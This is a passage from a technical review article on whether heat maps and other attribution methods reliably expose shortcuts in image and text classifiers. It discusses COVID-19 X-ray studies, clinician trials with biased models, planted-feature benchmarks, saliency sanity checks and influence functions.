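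The heat maps also highlighted a less obvious feature, the shoulders. They did so in positive X-rays, where the shoulders tended to touch the top of the picture, but not in negative ones, where the shoulders sat slightly lower. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray into the top corners, the heat map highlighted the shoulders and the log odds rose by 6.57, again more than for all but four of 1,000 random patches. Nobody would have thought of this edit without the maps, or at least not quickly, but the evidence that the shoulders' position affected the output came from the edit.

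These effects are large, but they come from individual pictures. They show that the markers and shoulders can influence a prediction, but not how much of the classifiers' overall accuracy depended on each.

### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital too

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a medical model at an outside hospital, as developers often do to check for shortcuts, can miss some of them. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks could still do both at new hospitals. If men are more often infected at both hospitals, a classifier can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. Patient positioning also differed similarly between infected and uninfected patients in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of COVID-19, since half disappeared at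 the new hospitals and some of the rest depended on these shared cues. They did not measure how much depended on the shared cues.

Some shortcuts have no specific location in an image. Sharpness, for example, is a property of the whole picture, so a heat map is a poor tool for finding differences in it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, tested COVID-19 datasets with classifiers designed to detect differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This agrees with the earlier warning about mixed collections and suggests that careful curation helps. But the test covers only two cues,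 so a dataset that passes may still contain telltale markers.

DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training pictures in the same way as the pictures the model will later receive. They also suggest predicting something closer to what an X-ray shows, such as a numerical rating of the visible signs of disease. They think hospitals should not use such a model until someone has examined it with explanation methods. This last recommendation is for developers, who can compare many maps and edit many pictures, whereas a doctor usually sees one map for one patient and has to make a decision.

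### A trial with a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help doctors in that position. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations to protect against errors by AI models, but there was little evidence that they worked. The study ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 US states. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not specialists in reading X-rays.

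Each clinician received nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist. Two cases without AI provided the baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heat map of the X-ray regions that influenced them.

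Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of assessments (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8).

| Model | Heat map | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased models, three for each patient, so a loss of 11.3 points is roughly one additional mistake per clinician. The heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, which was not statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but the maps are very unlikely to fully restore accuracy, because clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than without AI. With the standard model, the accuracy gains with and without maps have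 widely overlapping intervals, so this is weak evidence in favour of heat maps.

The accuracy figures don't explain why the maps failed to help. The maps may not have shown the bias clearly, or the clinicians may have seen something odd and followed the prediction anyway. The students in the husky experiment had an easier task because they saw several predictions together and only had to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose patients one at a time, and a region that looks slightly wrong in a single X-ray is easy to dismiss.

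A small 2026 study of cancer staging, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, suggests the same. In its interviews, one kind of explanation helped radiologists check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not evaluate the logic behind the classification, which is where a systematic bias would lie.

### Boxes compared with example pictures

A randomised study at Johns Hopkins University, published in *Radiology* in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and most of the 220 were still in training. They read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions said to have led to the advice, and the other saw global explanations,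 which were typical examples of the diagnosis for comparison.

No real model produced this advice. Radiologists selected the cases, and three of them drew the boxes and picked the examples to imitate a good AI system. The study therefore shows how physicians react when an explanation marks a location, but not whether such explanations are faithful to a model.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example pictures |
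|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians did badly with either explanation, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers note that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect an effect. Boxes also saved about four seconds per case on average.

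When the assistant's advice was correct, the boxes helped physicians who were not radiologists only if the assistant's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. Neither group rated advice with boxes as clearly more useful, so the physicians may not have noticed that the boxes affected them.

The researchers also calculated "simple trust", which is roughly how closely a physician's final answer agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers see a risk that boxes encourage physicians to accept bad advice without checking it. That is plausible, but simple trust also rises when physicians decide faster, even if they agree no more often. When the advice was wrong, accuracy hardly differed between the groups, so much of the increase in those cases may have come from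 faster decisions.

Both groups in this study worked with an explanation. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did compare marked with unmarked X-rays, and the marks helped non-specialists. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so following the marks was always the right decision.

### Do later studies agree?

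Two later studies are more favourable to heat maps. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024), radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with help from an AI system. Some saw only the system's predictions, and others also saw heat maps. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients, averaged 79.1% with predictions alone and 83.8% with heat maps added, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy X-rays without heat maps and 77% with them.

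*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites this result against critics who consider such explanations misleading. It concedes that the explanations can encourage too much reliance on AI but argues that this risk isn't unique to them. It also reports Senoner and colleagues' account of the result, which is that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The type of task may also have contributed, because a lung lesion is in one place, where a radiologist can check whether the model mistook a rib or a blood vessel for a tumour. COPD can affect both lungs throughout, which makes a highlighted region much harder to check.

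A 2026 mammography study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan examined wrong AI advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with Grad-CAM heat maps as well. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer.

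When radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists improved most, but the most experienced still followed about one in six of the altered recommendations.

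The errors in this study and the JAMA trial were of different kinds, which may explain the seemingly contradictory results. Pesapane and colleagues altered the recommendation after the model had produced it, and presumably left the heat map unchanged. The map could then conflict with the advice, for example by strongly highlighting a mass that the altered recommendation called harmless. In the JAMA trial, the bias was in the model, so it could affect both the prediction and the map. Heat maps may help people notice when an answer doesn't fit the model's own evidence, but do little when that evidence is bad.

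In the Milan study, readers always saw the heat maps in the third session, so practice with the cases and with the AI may explain some of the improvement, although the sessions were at least a month apart. The study included only six readers at one centre, and the error rate was far higher than expected of a working clinical system.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has a similar problem with the order of readings. Three radiologists assessed 912 images first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Seeing the same images a second time could account for part of the increase.

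*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a survey of 33 physicians. Although 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. The physicians preferred a box combined with a written report.

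### Heat maps from newer models

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* considered heat maps essential. One said the map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". That confidence is justified only if the map is faithful, and most medical evaluations don't test this. They usually measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted region with the one a radiologist marks.

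Heat maps have fallen short of even that easier standard. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes an older comparison in which seven methods located findings on chest X-rays significantly worse than radiologists did. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven. In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared radiologists' markings with heat maps from four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and two versions of LLaVA.

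On typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than templates showing where each disease usually occurs, according to the Russian report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). A map can therefore cover the right part of the lung without being based on where the disease is in that patient. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed that they could locate the finding in the image itself only on unusual cases, where the template points to the wrong place, and the two LLaVA models showed no such ability. Comparing maps with templates on unusual cases is a useful addition to the standard test because it separates knowledge about patients in general from evidence about one patient.

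The researchers also found that the models located disease less well when they weren't given the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested in The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, the heat map would not show the reason for the diagnosis.

Two radiologists who reviewed 124 cases preferred MedGemma's maps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. The researchers think a broader map may be more useful to a doctor who wants to see the tissue around an abnormality. That may well be true, but it concerns how plausible the maps are to doctors, not how faithfully they show what influenced the model.

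In some tests, a model may hardly need the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8% of 80 chest X-ray cases correctly. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 76%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The version given the X-rays scored 66.3%. A heat map could still highlight the lungs even when a vision-language model barely uses the image to answer.

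## Tests with planted features and known answers

To check whether a heat map is faithful, a researcher has to know what the model uses, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network. Many evaluations therefore compare the map with a box someone has drawn around the relevant object. Suppose a classifier detects cancer from a timestamp that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the timestamp and score badly because it would not overlap a radiologist's box around the tumour, while an unfaithful map that covered the tumour would score well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and concludes that agreement with human markings supports only the plausibility of a method.

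Tests that erase the highest-scoring regions can mislead when regions are redundant, as in the A, B, C model. Another common test, which retrains the model without those regions and checks whether accuracy falls, can mislead for the same reason. If the original model relied on one cue and the retrained model does equally well with another, the first cue wrongly appears unimportant. Researchers can instead build the data so that they know in advance which region the model must use.

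### Forcing a model to use a region

A model may ignore a planted cue, so planting one does not guarantee that the correct heat map is known. In one earlier test, every dog appeared on one kind of background and every bird on another, and the researchers assumed that a correct heat map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone or from the background alone, so the correct heat map was unknown.

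Their solution has two steps. They first keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, which weakens the link between the label and everything already in the picture. They then edit the picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive picture. For two classes, a model that ignores the edit has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

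With $r=0.5$ the new labels are random, with both equally likely, so a model that doesn't use the watermark can only guess. The chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 test pictures correctly is less than one in $10^{43}$, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

The region that should receive the score includes places where the cue is missing. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative picture by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that any of the edits could have changed, and calculate the share of the total score that falls inside it:

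$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the area. With $r=0.5$ and near-perfect accuracy, the share should be close to 100%.

### Heat maps of birds

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They assigned the labels at random and planted one kind of edit in the pictures for each network. The edit was a blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy networks passed 95% accuracy, and the researchers explained their predictions with input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

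None of the methods consistently gave the planted area nearly all of the score. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the area covered 40% of the picture and randomly scattered scores would have given 40%. The measure is strict, since faint noise over a large background can add up to more than a bright watermark that any viewer would notice. But this strictness cannot explain all of the maps' failures. Networks had to rely more on the edit as their accuracy rose during training, yet the edited area's share of the score rose steadily only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also worked better for larger watermarks, which limits its usefulness because developers mostly need help with cues they would otherwise overlook.

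In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ so that the bird itself became useful again. There is then no single correct share, but Shapley values set a lower limit. With $r=0.8$, a model with perfect accuracy is right every time with the watermark alone, at most 80% of the time with the bird alone, and half the time with neither. With only two possible orders, the Shapley value of the watermark is

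$$\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(0.5+0.2)=0.35,\qquad a\le 0.8$$

where $a$ is the accuracy with the bird alone. The two values add up to 0.5, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the total. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. For the other edits there was no such trend, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a related design, in which researchers add a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and train a classifier at each rate. As the rate rises, the classifiers come to rely on the block more than the real content, so a faithful method should give that content lower scores.

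The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that hiding segments, as methods like LIME do, can easily remove a watermark but is unlikely to create one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a language model, GPT-2 Small. The study applied attribution to features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts, and used pairs of sentences that differed only in a known expression of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores detected inserted sentiment at 0.792 and deleted sentiment at 0.520. A heat map may therefore explain a negative diagnosis poorly, because such a diagnosis often depends on something being absent.

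### Attention and rationale models

In a test on text, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

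The network, which was not a transformer, read each review forwards and backwards before applying attention, so each word's vector already contained information about its neighbours. That may explain the result, since attention to "beer" can pass on the information that the previous word was "the". A developer who looked at the attention weights would still have missed the only cue in the data.

Repeating the training produced different attention patterns. In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were all changed to a randomly chosen article. One network put all its attention on the matching articles, which looked like a perfect explanation. But over 11 training runs, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

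In a rationale model, one part selects some words and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. The model selects these words itself, so they are not a rationale mask. When all the articles matched the label, nearly all the rationale models selected articles almost perfectly. When only half of the articles matched, the models still selected mostly articles, but some of these had nothing to do with the label. Models trained by reinforcement learning selected such articles more often. A reader of the selection would wrongly think that these articles had influenced the prediction.

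The test assumes that a model has no use for regions unrelated to the label. That is reasonable for these reviews, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses exceptions called suppressor variables. For example, the brightness of the lung in an X-ray might depend on both disease and exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner depends only on exposure. The corner alone reveals nothing about disease, but a good model subtracts its brightness from the lung's to correct for exposure. The article criticises SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods for assigning importance to such variables. However, a score for the corner would be correct for a developer who wants to know what the model uses. It would be wrong only as evidence that the corner is related to the disease.

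### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods without planting any features, by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and comparing the heat maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heat map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network had learned. In the main version of the test, they started at the output and randomised one block of layers after another, 17 in all for the image network Inception v3.

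Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. This method computes an ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also produced almost the same maps throughout. Both methods' maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

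With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. One reason the outline remained visible is that black pixels score zero against a black baseline, whatever the weights. A white digit on black therefore stands out even if the gradients are noise, and a viewer who ignores the signs could easily mistake the visible shape for an explanation.

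In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape could not have helped the network classify a new picture.

These results depend partly on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a version of the test using pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. In this version, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network. With a single object per picture, a correct map and an edge map can be hard to tell apart. Guided Backpropagation's failure in the original test is a reason for caution, but it does not show that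 the method's maps never depend on the model.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map highlights the right regions, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights. Input gradients and Grad-CAM both passed, but neither reliably found the planted edits in the bird photographs.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the tests above, the researchers knew where to look. A developer who inherits a model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with classifiers for bone age in hand X-rays, arthritis in knee X-rays and dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures the model had put in other classes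 and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with shortcut})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

They called a model spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and shortcut.

The table shows how similar the heat maps for tagged pictures were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

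| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it when the model didn't. For dog breeds, the highlighting was almost the same in both cases. A bright tag on such a map is a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but not enough to conclude that it does.

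Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps did not reveal the problem when none of the inspected pictures contained the tag. For bone age, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the normal and spurious models had a similarity of 0.75 on ordinary X-rays. The other methods' maps were less similar (0.35 to 0.39), but the differences did not point to a tag, and a developer rarely has a normal copy of the model to compare against. All four methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

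They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept the user defines with example pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it produced fewer false positives than heat maps. But the scores for other concepts, such as the wrist bones, did not show that the model relied on the tag or the stripes.

Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

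| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody clearly rejected the spurious model without a warning, and that only the TCAV group did with one. This is a fair reading, since 3 is the middle of the scale. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful of the spurious model, but not enough to reject it.

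The students in the husky experiment did better, but the shortcut, snow, appeared throughout their pictures and was easy to recognise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more optimistic. It introduces a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts and concludes that some may be effective. However, a person would not necessarily notice a measurable difference between explanations.

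### Questions about pictures

Models that combine images and text can take shortcuts that involve both. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) pairs generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" In one dataset, some red squares are not left of the circle, so a model has to check their positions. In the other, every red square is left of the circle, so a model can count red squares and ignore the rest of the question.

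The same architecture, MDETR, was trained on each dataset. The model trained on the dataset with the trap got every answer right on its own data but only 49% on the other dataset. On sparse grids, its accuracy fell to 8% for counting questions with two reference objects but stayed at 100% for questions that didn't involve position. The other model was almost always correct. This confirms that the two models work differently, and a good explanation method should reveal the difference.

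The methods in the study largely failed to do so. For each model, Belsare and colleagues measured the share of the heat map's total score that fell on the objects relevant to the question. MultiViz, a gradient method, gave about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP, which applies Shapley values to pairs of image patches and words, gave 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the one with the shortcut, which made the worse model's explanation look better. On the dataset with misplaced squares, MultiSHAP highlighted both the misplaced squares and the correct ones.

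Belsare and colleagues count any score on a misplaced square as unfaithful because the square doesn't affect the correct answer. Removing the square wouldn't change the answer, but moving it to the left of the circle would. A model that reasons properly has to use the square's position to rule it out, so some of the score may be justified.

Another of their criticisms is debatable. EMAP, a method that estimates how much a model depends on combining image and text, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to the combination. They call this dependence hallucinated, but the model still needs the question to determine what to count (red squares) and the image to count them. EMAP may have measured the dependence correctly and still be useless for deciding whether the model understands "left of".

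*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a better result for a method that divides a prediction among the image, the text and their interaction, then flags inputs with an unusual division. At one threshold, it flagged every planted image shortcut and none of the shortcut-free inputs. The researchers kept only cases where the model verifiably followed the shortcut. The task was also easier than in GridVQA-X, because the method would presumably not flag a shortcut that leaves the balance between image and text unchanged.

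### What scores cannot show even in theory

A method may fail a planted-feature test because of a poor approximation or an unsuitable baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some failures remain even when the scores are computed exactly. Their theorem covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and *linear*, meaning roughly that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Grad-CAM and plain input gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

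The other assumption is that the class of possible models is moderately rich and includes functions that bend often enough, as neural networks can. Under these conditions, using the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input may work no better than random guessing. The theorem applies to questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision.

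An example with a single feature shows why. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and there are three possible models.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $\min(3x,\ 2-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $\min(2x,\ 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness alone fixes the score at 1 in every case, because only one feature can receive the difference. Yet a small increase in the feature raises the first output, lowers the second and doesn't affect the third. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 answers "the output will rise" with probability $q$. The user will be right about the first model with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1-q$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they do for someone who ignores the score. When a model adds up separate functions of several features, the same argument applies to each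 feature by linearity.

The scores in the table correctly measure how much the output differs from the baseline output, but people often use them to answer a different question. The result depends on how little the user knows about the model. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, a score of 1 would be enough to conclude that the output must rise. The theorem concerns what can happen in a rich class of models, so it doesn't show that scores are uninformative for every network in use.

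Simpler models can cause problems too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and suggests scoring those features together. In the A, B, C model, B and C would together score 1, exactly how much the output falls when both are deleted.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. A single extra run at 1.1 distinguishes the three models in the table. The input gradient at 1 also distinguishes them, with values of 1, -1 and 0, but only because the question concerns a small change. If the question is what happens when the feature drops to 0, the gradient is misleading and the complete score is correct.

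Some questions, such as how often a random edit to the background changes a prediction, take many runs to answer. The number of runs depends on the desired precision, not on the number of pixels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 random edits are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to estimate it to within 1 point.

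The spurious score is a query of this kind, as is DeGrave and colleagues' swapping of markers between X-rays. Both require someone to decide what to edit, and a heat map can help with that if the cue is visible and in one place, like the shoulders in the COVID-19 X-rays. For a cue like a blurred background, developers are probably better off listing likely artefacts and adding each in turn to the test pictures. For those who plan to use heat maps anyway, Zhou and colleagues suggest a "dry run", which involves training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature before applying the method to the real model.

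## Regions of training images as the source of an error

As the experiments with hospital tags showed, a heat map is a poor guide to a cue that is missing from the input it explains. Bacha and George (2025) constructed such a case in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs that contained sheep, then fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to tell sheep from cows. The network quickly learned to recognise sheep by the square. The test images had no squares, and the network frequently classified the sheep in them as cows.

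For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A developer seeing this map might conclude that the network had misclassified the sheep as a cow because of the animal's appearance. A better map might have highlighted the empty corner, since the missing square affected the prediction, but few people would have guessed why.

Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training data. Their method, training feature attribution, finds the training images that most influenced a given prediction and then scores the regions inside them. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the map of region scores for the top image highlighted the square more than the animal.

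### Influence functions

*Training influence* is the effect of a training example on the finished model. One can measure this effect on a prediction by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the predictions, but this is far too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining.

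Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures the model's error on example $z$. Suppose that one example gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, the model's weights start to move at the rate

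$$\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights towards a better fit to $z$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in each direction, and its inverse shrinks the movement where resistance is high. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the effect on a test example:

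$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If this number is negative, extra weight on $z$ lowers the test loss, so $z$ is a helpful example. Removing $z$ is equivalent to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the estimated change in test loss is $-\mathcal I/n$.

For example, if a model outputs the same number for every input and is trained to minimise half the squared error, that number will be the mean of the training labels. With labels of 0, 0, 6 and 6, the output is 3. The gradient for a label of 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives an estimated drop of 0.75 when one 6 is removed. The actual drop is 1, to 2. Removing both 6s lowers the output by 3, to 0, but the two estimates add up to only 1.5.

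The estimate is worse for the pair because, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains, standard influence functions add up the effects of single examples and miss interactions within a group. This matters for a shortcut like the red square because, if hundreds of training images carry it, removing any one of them changes very little.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss function, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the Hessian to keep the calculation stable and compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential training examples. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions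 for Linearizable Models* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied influence functions to vision transformers with up to 300 million parameters and language models with up to 52 billion, and that a common way of estimating the inverse Hessian can make the results unreliable in deep networks.

### From training images to pixels

Koh and Liang also derived a version for individual features of a training example, such as pixels:

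$$\mathcal I_{\text{pert}}(z,z_{\text{test}})^\top=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" estimates how the test loss responds to a small change in each input value of a training example. Koh and Liang used this estimate mainly to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. They targeted separately each of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. By making invisible changes to one of the 1,800 training images and retraining, they reversed the prediction for 335 of them. With changes to ten training images per test image, they reversed all but one. They retrained only the top layer of the network and expect the attack to be harder with more data. Still, the retraining confirmed that changing pixels in one training image can reverse the prediction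 on a test image.

They also used the formula to explain a mistake similar to the one with the sheep. From a dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A logistic regression trained on these data misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the "child" marker. For one misclassified child, however, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient, and the feature-level scores pointed to the "child" marker.

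Bacha and George tried influence functions on photographs but were dissatisfied, because the top training images were often outliers that did not resemble the test image. They used a simpler score, the cosine similarity of two gradients:

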